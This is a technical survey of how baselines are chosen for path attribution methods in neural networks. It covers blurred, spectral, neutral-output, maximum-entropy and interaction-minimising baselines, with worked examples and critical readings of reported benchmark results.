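A blank baseline is the same for every photograph, but a baseline can also be made by removing detail from the photograph being explained. A heavily blurred picture of a dog keeps roughly the right colours in the right places, though the fur and face are gone and a person can no longer tell the breed. On this view, the blurred copy is the baseline, and the attributions divide up what the missing detail adds to the score.

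### Blur as deletion

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used blur to delete parts of photographs. Their method searches for the smallest region whose deletion makes a network's score drop sharply, so they had to define deletion. They argue that the meaning of an explanation depends on the meaning of the change to the input, and they wanted changes that could plausibly happen when someone takes a picture.

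They considered filling a region with a flat colour, filling it with noise, and blurring it with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Flat colour and noise create sharp contrasts more easily than blurring does, and these can make the network respond oddly. In one photograph, a search using flat colour left a pole in place and drew sharp shapes in the sky.

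In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee use the blurred copy as a baseline for Integrated Gradients because it matches people's intuition of what missing information in a picture looks like. The factor $x_i - x_i'$ is then the difference between a pixel and the average of its neighbourhood. A black pixel at the edge of a killer whale's white patch differs from that average, so it can get credit, which it could not with a black baseline.

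A model with two input pixels shows why this can be an improvement. Let $F(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, which detects an edge between the pixels, whichever is brighter. The input $(0, 1)$ scores 1. With a black baseline, the first pixel stays at 0 along the whole path, so the second gets all the credit, even though the edge depends on both. The fully blurred copy of the input is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which has no edge and scores 0. Using it as the baseline gives each pixel half the credit.

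The blurred baseline fails on $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, which detects bright patches. The input $(1, 1)$ also scores 1, but blurring leaves a uniform patch unchanged, so the baseline equals the input and both attributions are zero. A black baseline gives each pixel one half. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee describe this weakness as a bias towards high-frequency information, meaning detail that changes over short distances.

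### Blur Integrated Gradients

On the straight line from a blurred copy to the photograph, the halfway point contains all the fine detail at half its contrast. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, proposed a path on which the detail itself appears gradually. Their method, Blur Integrated Gradients, passes through ever less blurred copies of the photograph. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between pixels $i$ and $j$, the brightness of pixel $i$ at blur level $t$ is

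$$L_i(t) = \sum_j \frac{1}{\pi t}\,e^{-d_{ij}^2/t}\,x_j ,$$

and its attribution is

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i(x) = \int_{t=\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial F\big(L(t)\big)}{\partial L_i}\,\frac{dL_i}{dt}\,dt .$$

This is the general path formula with blur in place of the straight line. In practice the user picks a maximum blur $t_m$ and a series of levels $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_m$. At each level the program blurs the photograph, computes the gradient of the class score for that copy, and multiplies each pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel between this copy and the next sharper one. The attribution is the sum of these products:

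$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(L(t_k)\big)}{\partial L_i}\,\big[L_i(t_{k-1}) - L_i(t_k)\big] .$$

Where credit accumulates along the path shows how much detail the network needs. In one comparison, most of the credit for "steel arch bridge" came as the standard deviation of the blur fell from 6 pixels to 3, while most of the credit for "maltese dog" came as it fell from 3 to 0. Bridges and dogs fill similar amounts of the frame in this dataset, so Xu and colleagues think the difference arises because telling dog breeds apart takes fine detail.

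They also checked one explanation against the network's behaviour. The network had correctly classified a container as "eggnog". Blur Integrated Gradients credited the label on the packaging, while Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline credited the top of the container. The network classified similar containers without the label as "water jug", which suggests it did depend on the label.

The larger comparison used boxes that people had drawn around objects in 9,684 photographs. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement between heat map and box, Blur Integrated Gradients scored 0.738, a black baseline 0.710 and a combined black and white baseline 0.729. On 141 retina images, blur scored 0.831 and black 0.828. These gains are small, and credit inside the box shows only that the map highlights the object, which may not be what the network relies on.

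The method still needs a starting image, although Xu and colleagues present it as removing the need for a baseline. They ask for a maximum blur large enough to leave an "information-less" image, and a very strongly blurred photograph is close to a single flat colour. The method therefore starts near a blank image and differs from the previous view mainly in its path.

On a straight-line path, a pixel with the same value in the input and the baseline gets no credit. The blur path reduces this problem because such a pixel can brighten and then darken again as its surroundings blend into it. It gets credit if the gradient differs between the brightening and the darkening.

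### The argument that blurring adds nothing

Xu and colleagues' main argument for their path is that blurring destroys features without creating new ones. If a change to the photograph adds a feature, the score may respond to it, and the explanation will highlight something that is not in the photograph. They attribute one such failure to this effect, in which an explanation of a starfish image, computed with a noise baseline, highlighted irrelevant regions.

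Their argument rests on scale-space theory, the mathematical study of images at different levels of blur. It requires that, as blur increases, a local peak in brightness never gets brighter and a local dip never gets darker. Gaussian blur meets this condition because it spreads brightness the way heat spreads through a metal plate:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial t} = \frac{1}{4}\nabla^2 L ,$$

where $\nabla^2 L$, the Laplacian, is negative at a point brighter than its surroundings and positive at a darker one. Peaks therefore sink and dips fill in. Fading a photograph to black darkens its dips, which breaks the condition, and mixing in noise creates new peaks and dips. Xu and colleagues cite a theorem that the Gaussian is the only symmetric filter that meets the condition, varies continuously with the blur level, and gives the same result in two steps as in one.

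Lindeberg (2023) explains in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives* that blurring never increases the number of peaks and dips in a one-dimensional signal. For images, the theory guarantees only that existing peaks will not rise and existing dips will not deepen, and new peaks can appear. Carreira-Perpiñán and Williams (2003), in *An isotropic Gaussian mixture can have more modes than components*, describe two hills of different heights joined by a narrow rising ridge, so that only the higher one is a peak. Moderate blurring flattens the ridge, and the lower hill becomes a peak as well. They also show that blurring three dots at the corners of an equilateral triangle produces a fourth peak in the middle when the standard deviation of the blur is between about 0.707 and 0.739 of the distance from the centre to a corner.

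Such cases are rare, and a little irregularity in the triangle removes the extra peak. The pixel grid causes another small departure from the theory. Xu and colleagues cite Lindeberg's *Scale-Space for Discrete Signals* for their theorem, but that paper derives a different filter for one-dimensional data on a grid and warns that a Gaussian sampled at the grid points can break the scale-space conditions. The 2023 paper finds that sampling works well once the standard deviation exceeds about one pixel, so the problem affects only the least blurred part of the path.

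A more serious gap is that the theorem concerns brightness, while an explanation depends on what the network detects. When Xu and colleagues followed photographs of lemons along the blur path, the wrong label that most often came just before "lemon" was "ping pong ball". As a violin recording was blurred, its label changed to "synthesizer", then "singing bowl", "sine wave" and finally "silence". They take these as signs of a natural path, since a blurred lemon resembles a ping-pong ball. But blurring can lead a network to detect an object that isn't in the photograph, even though no peak got brighter.

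They tested naturalness on 50 photographs from each of 100 classes. For each photograph, they took the last wrong label on the path and measured its distance from the true label in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The average distance was 8.59 for the blur path and 9.17 for the straight path from noise. The blur path's advantage is small, and it barely passed their statistical test of whether the difference exceeded 0.25 (a test statistic of 1.674 against a threshold of 1.660).

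### Adding detail from coarse to fine

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* also introduces detail last, but it can start from any baseline and uses a black image by default. For each colour channel it treats the difference between photograph and baseline as a matrix and splits it by singular value decomposition:

$$x - x' = \sum_{r} \sigma_r\,u_r v_r^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 .$$

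Each component $\sigma_r u_r v_r^{\top}$ is a simple pattern, one column profile repeated across the image at varying strength. In photographs the components with large $\sigma_r$ tend to hold the overall structure, and those with small $\sigma_r$ hold texture and noise. The path brings in the large components first:

$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \sum_r \phi_r(\alpha)\,\sigma_r u_r v_r^{\top}, \qquad \phi_r(\alpha) = \min\!\Big(\max\!\Big(\frac{\alpha - s_r}{\omega}, 0\Big), 1\Big),$$

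with $s_r = (1-\omega)(1 - \sigma_r/\sigma_1)$. The parameter $\omega$ controls how much the components overlap, and the study sets it to 0.4. The largest component then grows from $\alpha = 0$ to 0.4, one half its size from 0.3 to 0.7, and the smallest from about 0.6 to 1. With $\omega = 1$ all the components grow together and the path is the usual straight line.

This path can credit a black pixel even from a black baseline. In a two-by-two image with three white pixels (1) and one black pixel (0), the largest component alone gives the black pixel a brightness of 0.45, and the smaller component later brings it back to zero. Because the pixel's brightness changes along the path, it can receive credit. The largest component also gives the diagonally opposite white pixel a brightness of 1.17, brighter than white, so the path can pass through images that no camera would produce.

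The study tested how much the baseline matters on 500 ImageNet photographs with the network ResNet18. Its score, DiffID, combines two tests that rank the pixels by attribution and track the network's confidence as pixels are added or removed in that order. DiffID is the result for adding pixels minus the result for removing them, so it is high when a few top-ranked pixels are enough to produce the prediction and removing them eliminates it. The study included Guided Integrated Gradients, which moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first.

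| Method | Black baseline | Average colour | Blurred copy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Switching the baseline from black to a blurred copy of the photograph nearly doubles the score of plain Integrated Gradients, with the same network, photographs and path. Much of a new path's apparent advantage can therefore come from the baseline used in the comparison. Spectral Integrated Gradients leads plain Integrated Gradients by 0.189 when both start from black, but by only 0.010 when both start from a blurred copy.

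The best baseline in the table changes with the path. It is the blurred copy for the straight line, the average colour for the guided path and black for the spectral path, so the table does not show that blur is the best account of missing information. DiffID also uses only the ranking of the pixels, so two baselines can score the same while dividing the prediction very differently. The result may also depend on how a test removes pixels, since removing them by blurring may favour a blurred baseline.

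Nor does a small range make a method more correct, since a different baseline poses a different question.

To separate the effect of the coarse-to-fine order from that of the decomposition, another experiment in the study kept the order but replaced the singular value decomposition with other ways of splitting an image. Averaged over three datasets and three networks, the score was 0.273 for cosine waves of increasing frequency, 0.335 for wavelets, 0.351 for a pyramid of blurred images and 0.405 for the singular value decomposition. In the study's main results, the straight line averages about 0.288 on the same datasets and networks. Adding detail from coarse to fine therefore does not guarantee a better score, since the cosine version did slightly worse than the straight line, which adds all the detail at once.

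### What remains in the baseline

The amount of blur is a free choice. Fong and Vedaldi used a standard deviation of up to 10 pixels. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee used 20 and called their settings "somewhat arbitrary". The spectral study ran Blur Integrated Gradients with a maximum of 35.

Brocki and Chung (2022) explain in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* that a little blur removes almost no information, more blur removes more but is more likely to create artifacts, and a very large amount leaves something like a flat colour. They chose a blur of 14 pixels because they required ResNet-50's accuracy to drop to zero on fully blurred photographs. At zero accuracy the network no longer gives the right answer, but it may still give a wrong one with confidence.

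No single amount of blur suits every photograph. In the bridge example, most of the network's evidence was present once the blur fell to 3 pixels. A baseline with that much blur would score highly for "steel arch bridge", so by completeness the attributions would sum only to the small difference between its score and the photograph's. For the dog, the same blur would remove most of the evidence.

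Features that the baseline keeps get little or no credit. Blurring keeps large areas of colour, so a blurred baseline would understate the role of yellow in a network that recognises lemons partly by their colour. Xu and colleagues show the effect with a photograph of a baboon. Using a grey copy as the baseline highlighted the pink face and bottom, while Blur Integrated Gradients highlighted the shape of the head and limbs. They accept that their method is biased towards shape. The spectral study likewise finds that its heat maps concentrate on outlines.

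Tan (2022) argues in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* that a baseline containing information from the input violates the definition of a baseline. This objection is strong if the attributions are supposed to account for the whole prediction, but weaker if the user wants to know what the detail in a photograph contributed, because the blurred copy is then a sensible comparison. But each photograph has its own baseline with its own score, so the attributions for two photographs explain differences from different starting scores.

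The maximum-distance baseline is an extreme case of a baseline that depends on the input. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee built it to avoid blindness by giving every pixel the valid value farthest from its actual one. With brightness from 0 to 1, pixels darker than one half become white and the rest become black, so every pixel differs from its baseline by at least one half. But this produces a harsh negative of the photograph, in which a dark whale on a pale background becomes a white whale on a black one. Tan points out that the baseline shows the outlines of objects, and Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that it does not really represent missing information.

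When the edge detector is given the input $(0, 1)$, the maximum-distance baseline is $(1, 0)$, which has an equally strong edge, so both score 1. Along the straight path, the difference $x_1 - x_2$ goes from 1 to −1, and the gradients in the first half cancel those in the second. Both pixels therefore get zero attribution even though their values change, because the baseline contains the feature that the explanation should find.

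### Sound, text and tables

Removing detail makes sense where neighbouring features carry information together. Xu and colleagues argue that in images and sound a single pixel or moment is never influential by itself, because the information lies in edges, textures and frequencies. They applied their method to an audio network whose input is a spectrogram, a picture of a recording's frequencies over time. The network had labelled violin recordings as both "music" and "violin". Their method gave positive credit to the lower frequencies for "music" and to the higher ones for "violin".

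Text is ordered but has no obvious coarse version. Blurring a sentence would average the embeddings of neighbouring words, so "not good" would become two vectors somewhere between "not" and "good", which may not mean anything. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument relies on the input having a geometry, which they think language lacks.

The spectral study tested this on 500 examples from each of two review collections, using two language models per collection. Blur Integrated Gradients scored below plain Integrated Gradients in all four cases, for example 0.168 against 0.228 for BERT-base on film reviews. A strict order from large components to small ones also scored below it in three of the four. The spectral method came close to plain Integrated Gradients only when $\omega$ was near 1, where its path is almost the straight line.

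The columns of a table don't even have a natural order, and averaging a patient's age with the blood pressure in the next column produces a meaningless number. Someone could smooth hourly blood sugar readings over time, but a single reading has no detail to remove, so any typical value to replace it has to come from other patients.

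## The view that the model decides what counts as no information

A black or blurred image looks uninformative to a person, but a network may respond to it strongly. For a classifier that sorts images into black and white ones, a black image is the clearest possible example of one class, so it cannot represent an absence of evidence. Tan uses this case to show that "uninformative" is ambiguous, because an input can be uninformative to people, to the model, or relative to the training data. Attributions describe the model's behaviour, so on this view the model's output should determine whether an input is uninformative.

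Sundararajan and colleagues had already asked for a baseline with a near-zero score, but they left the user to judge whether it contained any signal. Later researchers tried to replace that judgement with a calculation. Their approach also suits tabular data. A patient's record has no black or blurred version, but the user can run any record through a classifier and check whether the output is neutral.

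### Neutral for a decision

In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020), Izzo, Lipani and colleagues define neutrality by how people use the model. The neutrality value is the prediction at which the user's choice changes. For example, if a bank refuses loans when the predicted risk of default exceeds 20 per cent, the neutrality value is 0.2.

The best argument for this definition comes from completeness. If the baseline's output is 0.2 and an applicant's predicted risk is 0.35, the attributions add up to 0.15, the margin by which the applicant failed. They therefore explain the quantity that the decision depended on. With a baseline of zeros, they would instead explain the difference between this applicant's predicted risk and that of an applicant with no income and an age of zero, which is of no interest to the bank.

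The user chooses the neutrality value, so it need not be the point where the model is least certain. A risk of 0.2, for example, means the model gives the applicant an 80% chance of repaying. The two are the same only for a two-class model with a threshold of 0.5.

### Many inputs share a neutral output

A neutral output usually doesn't determine the baseline. In the earlier example, pay is $F = x_1x_2$, hours times wage. Suppose someone accepts a job only if it pays more than 1, and takes one with two hours at a wage of 3. The neutrality value is 1, so there are 5 units of pay to explain. Pay is 1 at each of the baselines $(1, 1)$, $(2, 0.5)$ and $(\tfrac13, 3)$. The first gives 2 units of credit to the hours and 3 to the wage, the second gives all 5 to the wage, and the third gives all 5 to the hours.

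Every baseline of the form $(t, 1/t)$ is neutral, and the attributions are

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2.5 + \frac{1}{t} - 1.5t, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 2.5 - \frac{1}{t} + 1.5t .$$

At $t = 0.1$, where the baseline is a tenth of an hour at a wage of 10, the attributions are 12.35 for hours and −7.35 for the wage. Neutrality fixes the total attribution but does not limit how it is divided among the features.

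Larger inputs leave even more freedom in choosing a neutral baseline. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features. Requiring equal probabilities for 1,000 classes imposes only 999 conditions, so there are typically about 149,500 independent ways to alter a neutral image slightly while keeping it neutral.

An output can also be neutral because strong pieces of evidence cancel. Let $F = x_1 - x_2$, where an output of 0 is neutral, and let the input be $(3, 1)$. The baseline $(0, 0)$ contains no evidence for either side and gives attributions of 3 and −1. The baseline $(5, 5)$ contains a lot of evidence for both sides and gives −2 and 4. The output is 0 at both baselines, so the user cannot tell from it which one contains no evidence.

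Izzo and colleagues recognise that infinitely many inputs produce a neutral output. Choosing one as the baseline therefore requires a second rule, which largely determines the explanation.

### Matching percentiles

Izzo and colleagues' rule is to make every feature equally favourable relative to its own distribution in the data. They start with a single-layer network, whose output is a continuous function of the weighted sum $\sum_j \theta_j x_j$ that never falls as the sum rises. For each number $p$ between 0 and 1, they define a "fair" baseline with the values

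$$x_j^{p} = \begin{cases} C_j^{-1}(p) & \text{if } \theta_j > 0,\\ C_j^{-1}(1-p) & \text{if } \theta_j \le 0, \end{cases}$$

where $C_j^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a fraction $p$ of the data for feature $j$ lies. If debt raises the predicted risk and income lowers it, the fair baseline at $p = 0.3$ has debt at the 30th percentile and income at the 70th.

They prove that one of these baselines is neutral. At $p = 0$ every feature has the value that lowers the output most, so the output is at its minimum, and at $p = 1$ it is at its maximum. If each feature's distribution is continuous and has no gaps, the output changes continuously with $p$, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals the neutrality value at some $p$. If the output strictly increases with the weighted sum, there is only one such $p$. To find the baseline, a program raises $p$ from 0 in small steps until the output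 is close enough to neutral.

Because the rule uses percentiles, it gives the same result whether income is in dollars or thousands of dollars. But it makes the explanation depend on other people's data. The construction also works in the pay example, because pay increases with both hours and wage. If hours and wages in the population are both spread evenly between 0 and 4, the fair neutral baseline is $(1, 1)$. If wages are instead spread evenly between 0 and 16, the baseline is $(0.5, 2)$, and for the same job the credit for hours changes from 2 to 3.75 and the credit for wage from 3 to 1.25.

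The rule also treats each feature separately, so it can combine values that rarely occur together. If height raises an output and weight lowers it, the baseline at $p = 0.1$ is a person at the 10th percentile for height and the 90th for weight. The proof does not cover yes-or-no features, because their distributions are not continuous.

Networks with several layers are harder to handle, since raising a feature may increase one hidden unit and decrease another. Izzo and colleagues work backwards from the output. They find neutral values for the last hidden layer, treat each as the neutrality value of the unit that produces it, and repeat the process down to the input. A unit that feeds several later units may need a different neutral value for each, so they make a separate copy for each. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 10,000 baselines, and adding a third such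 layer makes it a million. Each baseline goes to a different copy of a first-layer unit, so the user has no single applicant to inspect as the starting point.

Izzo and colleagues tested the method by computing Baseline Shapley values on 100 synthetic datasets, each with five independent features, and on credit-card client records with 23 features, used to predict default. They compared the neutral baseline, set at 0.5, with zeros, feature averages, random draws from the data, and the observation farthest from the input.

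In one test they replaced features with their baseline values and tracked $|\log(F/(1-F))|$, which is zero when the output is 0.5. This measure fell steadily to zero on all the data only with the neutral baseline. With that baseline it was guaranteed to end at zero, however, because replacing every feature produces the baseline, which they had chosen to have an output of 0.5.

The other test, ROAR (remove and retrain), is more independent. It replaces each example's most important features with averages, retrains the network, and measures how much performance drops. Random draws from the data did best on the synthetic datasets, followed by zeros and the neutral baseline, while the neutral baseline did best on the credit-card data. Izzo and colleagues conclude that random draws and the neutral baseline rank features about equally well. The test uses only rankings, so it cannot assess the method's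 main advantage, that the attributions add up to the margin over the threshold.

### The nearest neutral input

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, propose a different rule for two-class models. They want the baseline to lie on the decision boundary, where the model's output is 0.5, within the range of the training data, and as close as possible to the input being explained. The straight line from the nearest boundary point to the input cannot cross the boundary again, because any other crossing point would be nearer to the input. They argue that extra crossings corrupt the explanation because the attribution then includes gradients from unrelated parts of the boundary.

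The Informed Baseline Search algorithm starts from a data point and moves it part of the way towards a random training example from the class the model did not assign the point to. The step is larger when the model's output is further from 0.5. The algorithm repeats this until the output is close enough to 0.5. The user runs it many times and picks the nearest of the resulting boundary points.

Since every step goes towards a real example, the result is always a weighted average of real examples. This keeps it away from regions far outside the data but does not make it realistic, because a weighted average of two photographs looks like one picture laid over the other.

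Morasso and colleagues tested the search only on synthetic data. They used two datasets with two features, one with three, and 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 features mattered. On the two-feature data, the boundary points matched those found by SplineCAM, a method that computes the boundary exactly. They also compared two boundary points as baselines for the same input. The nearest one gave every feature a positive attribution, while a distant one gave a mix of positive and negative attributions. They regard the distant baseline's attributions as corrupted, but they had no independent record of the correct ones.

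The positive signs follow from the geometry. At the nearest boundary point, the line to the input runs in the same direction as the gradient, so each feature's change has the same sign as its partial derivative. In a logistic model, $F(x) = \sigma(z)$ with $z = w \cdot x + b$, where $\sigma$ turns the raw score $z$ into a probability, the gradient keeps this direction along the whole line. The nearest neutral baseline is $x' = x - zw/\lVert w\rVert^2$, and the attributions are

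$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \frac{w_i^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\Big(F(x) - \tfrac12\Big).$$

*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) derives the corresponding formula for attributing a prediction to concepts, such as "striped", in a network's last layer.

The input affects only the total, $F(x) - \tfrac12$, while the weights alone determine each feature's share. If the weights are 2 and 1, the first feature gets 80 per cent of the credit for every input. A patient with high blood pressure and normal cholesterol would get the same split as one with the opposite readings. This makes the rule a poor way to explain an individual patient's prediction.

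The rule also depends on the units, because it needs a distance between inputs. The table shows the attributions in the pay example under the percentile and nearest-point rules. Pay is 1 at every baseline in the table.

| Rule | Baseline (hours, wage) | Credit to hours | Credit to wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentile, wages up to 4 | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Same percentile, wages up to 16 | (0.5, 2) | 3.75 | 1.25 |
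| Nearest point, time in hours | (0.36, 2.79) | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| Nearest point, time in minutes | (2.00, 0.50) | 0.00 | 5.00 |

Measuring working time in minutes instead of hours makes any change in it numerically 60 times larger, so the nearest neutral job has almost the same working time but a lower wage. Users often rescale features to equal variance before training, which removes the dependence on units, but the choice of scale still affects which point is nearest.

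### The input that leaves the model most uncertain

Tan defines emptiness by the entropy of the model's output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. The maximum-entropy baseline is

$$x' = \arg\max_{x} H(x), \qquad H(x) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c(x)\log p_c(x),$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the probability of class $c$. Entropy is highest when all the classes are equally likely. A program finds the baseline by gradient ascent, changing the input step by step in the direction that raises the entropy. One search per model is enough, because the same baseline serves for every input.

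Tan first tested the idea on small artificial tables in which only some of the features determined the label, so the correct explanation was known. Tan tried every constant baseline in the valid range and measured how far the attributions were from the correct ones. The error was smallest close to where the entropy peaked.

A similar experiment used networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The correct attributions are unknown, so Tan used a weighted combination of 17 attribution methods as the reference. For two networks, entropy was highest near a baseline of zero, and the best baseline was also near zero. For the other two, entropy peaked well away from zero, and the best baselines tended to move in the same direction. This supports the idea that zero works well only when the model is uncertain there, but the evidence is limited because the reference was a mixture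 of attribution methods.

Tan also used a new deletion test to compare baselines. The test replaces the pixels that have positive attributions and measures how far the output moves towards maximum entropy. The table gives average scores, where higher is better. One version of the maximum-entropy baseline uses a single brightness for the whole image, and the other can be any image. The ResNet18 network classifies small photographs of animals and vehicles from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

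| Network | Random ranking | Zeros | Gaussian noise | Maximum entropy, one brightness | Maximum entropy, any image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.010 | 0.272 | 0.274 | 0.277 | 0.321 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.160 | 0.531 | 0.493 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.322 | 0.383 | 0.451 | 0.390 | 0.445 |

The test replaces pixels with values from the maximum-entropy baseline, which should favour that baseline. But Gaussian noise scored slightly higher on ResNet18, and the unrestricted version did worse than a baseline of zeros on the convolutional network. On ResNet18 a random ranking scored 0.322, so much of every method's score there came from the replacement values rather than the ranking.

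Many inputs give nearly equal probabilities, and the one that gradient ascent reaches can depend on where it starts. The definition does not require that input to look like data or to be free of patterns that people cannot see. The same kind of search produces adversarial examples, so high entropy does not rule out the artifacts that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about.

### A reference among outputs

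*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses a model output as its reference point instead of an input. This output is the uniform distribution, in which all 1,000 classes are equally likely. The method gradually changes the photograph so that the model's output moves towards this distribution, and it uses the resulting image as the baseline.

The method first plans a sequence of outputs. The square roots of a set of probabilities have squares that add up to 1, so they give a point on a sphere. The plan follows the shortest arc on that sphere from the photograph's output $p$ to the uniform distribution $q$:

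$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p} + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{q},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\sqrt p$ and $\sqrt q$. Squaring the entries of $s(\alpha)$ turns them back into probabilities. For a two-class model that is certain of its answer, the halfway point gives that class a probability of about 0.85, while a straight line would give 0.75. This way of measuring distance between distributions is the Fisher–Rao geometry. Martino and Tschiatschek use it because, apart from its overall scale, it is the only such geometry that stays the same when the data are summarised without losing statistical information.

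The method then looks for images that produce the planned outputs. At each step it computes the gradient $g$ of the mismatch between the current output and the next planned one, and solves

$$(G + \lambda I + \gamma_1 L^{\top}L)\,v = g + \gamma_2 L^{\top}L\,x$$

for a direction $v$. The matrix $G$ describes how strongly the output distribution responds to small changes in the image, $\lambda$ discourages large changes to the pixels, and $L$ measures how rough an image is. The terms with $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ therefore favour smooth changes and smooth images. The method moves the image against $v$ by a limited amount and repeats the process. Along the way it adds up the gradients of the class's raw score, as in any path method, and finally reverses the signs because the path began at the photograph.

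Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on 1,001 photographs and six networks. In one test, they restored pixels to a blurred image in order of attribution and measured how closely the network's confidence recovered in proportion to the attribution restored. FRInGe had the highest average on five of the six networks. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, against 0.577 for Blur Integrated Gradients and 0.443 for Integrated Gradients. When the measure used only the ranking of the pixels, Blur Integrated Gradients led with 0.563 against 0.492 for FRInGe, possibly helped by the blurring in the test. They tuned FRInGe's settings on some of the same photographs, so its scores may be somewhat too high.

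The method took between 4.7 and 22 times as long as Integrated Gradients with 300 steps. On ResNet-18 it took 55 seconds per image instead of 3. A simpler version, FRInGe-B, uses only the probability of the explained class against all the others. In a trial on 64 images, it took 0.6 seconds per image, compared with 6.5 for the full method, but its attributions missed the required total by an average of 48 per cent instead of 5.5 per cent.

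The final image may also be far from neutral. Martino and Tschiatschek measured the gap between the model's output for it and the uniform distribution, on a scale from 0 to about 6.9, which means complete certainty about one class. For ResNet-50 the average gap was 2.4 with no limit on how far pixels could move in a step. That is about as uncertain as an even split over 88 classes instead of 1,000. Limiting the steps tended to widen the gap but brought the sum of the attributions closer to the required total, although on ResNet-50 it was still off by an average of 42 per cent.

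The smoothing terms are essential. When Martino and Tschiatschek followed the planned outputs with plain gradient steps, the entropy changed substantially while the photograph still looked much the same. With the Fisher–Rao geometry but no smoothing, the changes were still fine speckles. That version did worse than plain Integrated Gradients on five of the six networks, including ResNet-18, where it scored 0.399. The model's output alone therefore did not identify a useful baseline. The improvement depended on the assumption that photographs should change smoothly, which did not come from the model.

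### Training the model to treat a blank as neutral

*Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) chooses the all-zero molecule as its blank and then trains the model to give it a neutral prediction. Each batch of 99 training examples contained 33 real molecules, 33 blanks labelled 1 and 33 blanks labelled 0. The conflicting labels pushed the model's prediction for the blank to 0.5.

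Training the model to give a neutral output on a chosen blank input solves the problem of choosing among many neutral inputs, since the researchers pick the input first. They can pick one that a chemist would also consider blank. But someone who wants to explain an existing model would have to retrain it, and the attributions would then describe the retrained version. The training also sets the output only at the blank, so the model may still behave oddly on the partly blank molecules along the path.

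### The fewest interactions

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, examine how the model combines features rather than whether its output is neutral. A bird classifier may respond to a forehead, eyes and beak only when all three are present, so hiding the forehead should remove the whole effect. If the baseline only blurs the forehead, part of the effect remains and looks like a separate effect of the eyes and beak.

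They measure the effect of each group of features $S$ by

$$U_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |S'|}\, v(S'),$$

where $v(S')$ is the model's output when the features in $S'$ have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. The formula takes the output for the whole group and removes everything that smaller groups explain. Ren and colleagues define the best baseline as the one that leaves the fewest groups with a sizeable effect.

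Ren and colleagues give the example $f = w(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$ at the input $(3, 4)$, where $f = w$. With the baseline $(2, 3)$, the only effect is the pair's, which is $w$, and each feature gets a Shapley value of $0.5w$. With the baseline $(1, 1)$, the output starts at $2w$, the separate effects of the two features are $-4w$ and $-3w$, and the pair's effect is $6w$, so the Shapley values are $-w$ and 0. Ren and colleagues call these values incorrect, but the values add up to the change in output from $(1, 1)$. They are incorrect only if one accepts that the baseline giving the simplest description of the model represents the true absence of its features.

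The criterion can conflict with neutrality. For the pay function, the baseline $(0, 0)$ leaves only one effect, the 6 units that hours and wage produce together. The neutral baseline $(1, 1)$ leaves three effects, 1 from hours, 2 from the wage and 2 from both together. The criterion therefore favours $(0, 0)$, although the output there is 0, which is below the value at which the person would accept the job.

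Choosing the baseline that gives the simplest explanation also requires many inputs to work properly. For this job alone, $(2, 0)$ is as simple as $(0, 0)$, since all 6 units are attributed to the wage. Using the job itself as the baseline would be simpler still, because a baseline equal to the input gives no feature any effect. Ren and colleagues define the best baseline as the one with the fewest effects in total over a set of inputs. An exact search takes too much computation for images, so their program learns baseline values that reduce the effects of adding a feature when few others are present.

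On 20 MNIST images and 20 from CIFAR-10, they measured how much interaction was left after hiding random parts of each image, where lower is better. On MNIST the learned baseline scored 0.22, against 0.30 for average values and 1.17 for zeros. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.12, against 0.40 for the best alternative, which fills in the hidden parts based on the visible ones. Since the method learns its baselines by suppressing these interactions, the results show mainly that the learning works. White noise also triggered far fewer strong interactions than normal images did, which is more independent support for the link between interactions and information.

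They also tested the method on 100 artificial functions whose best baselines they could work out, and it recovered about 98 per cent of the values. In another test they built a decision tree for MNIST with known Shapley values. The learned baseline gave the right value for 96.8 per cent of the features, compared with 93.0 per cent for a baseline of zeros. The correct baselines for the artificial functions rest on the same principle of simplicity as the method, so the first test cannot show whether that principle is right.

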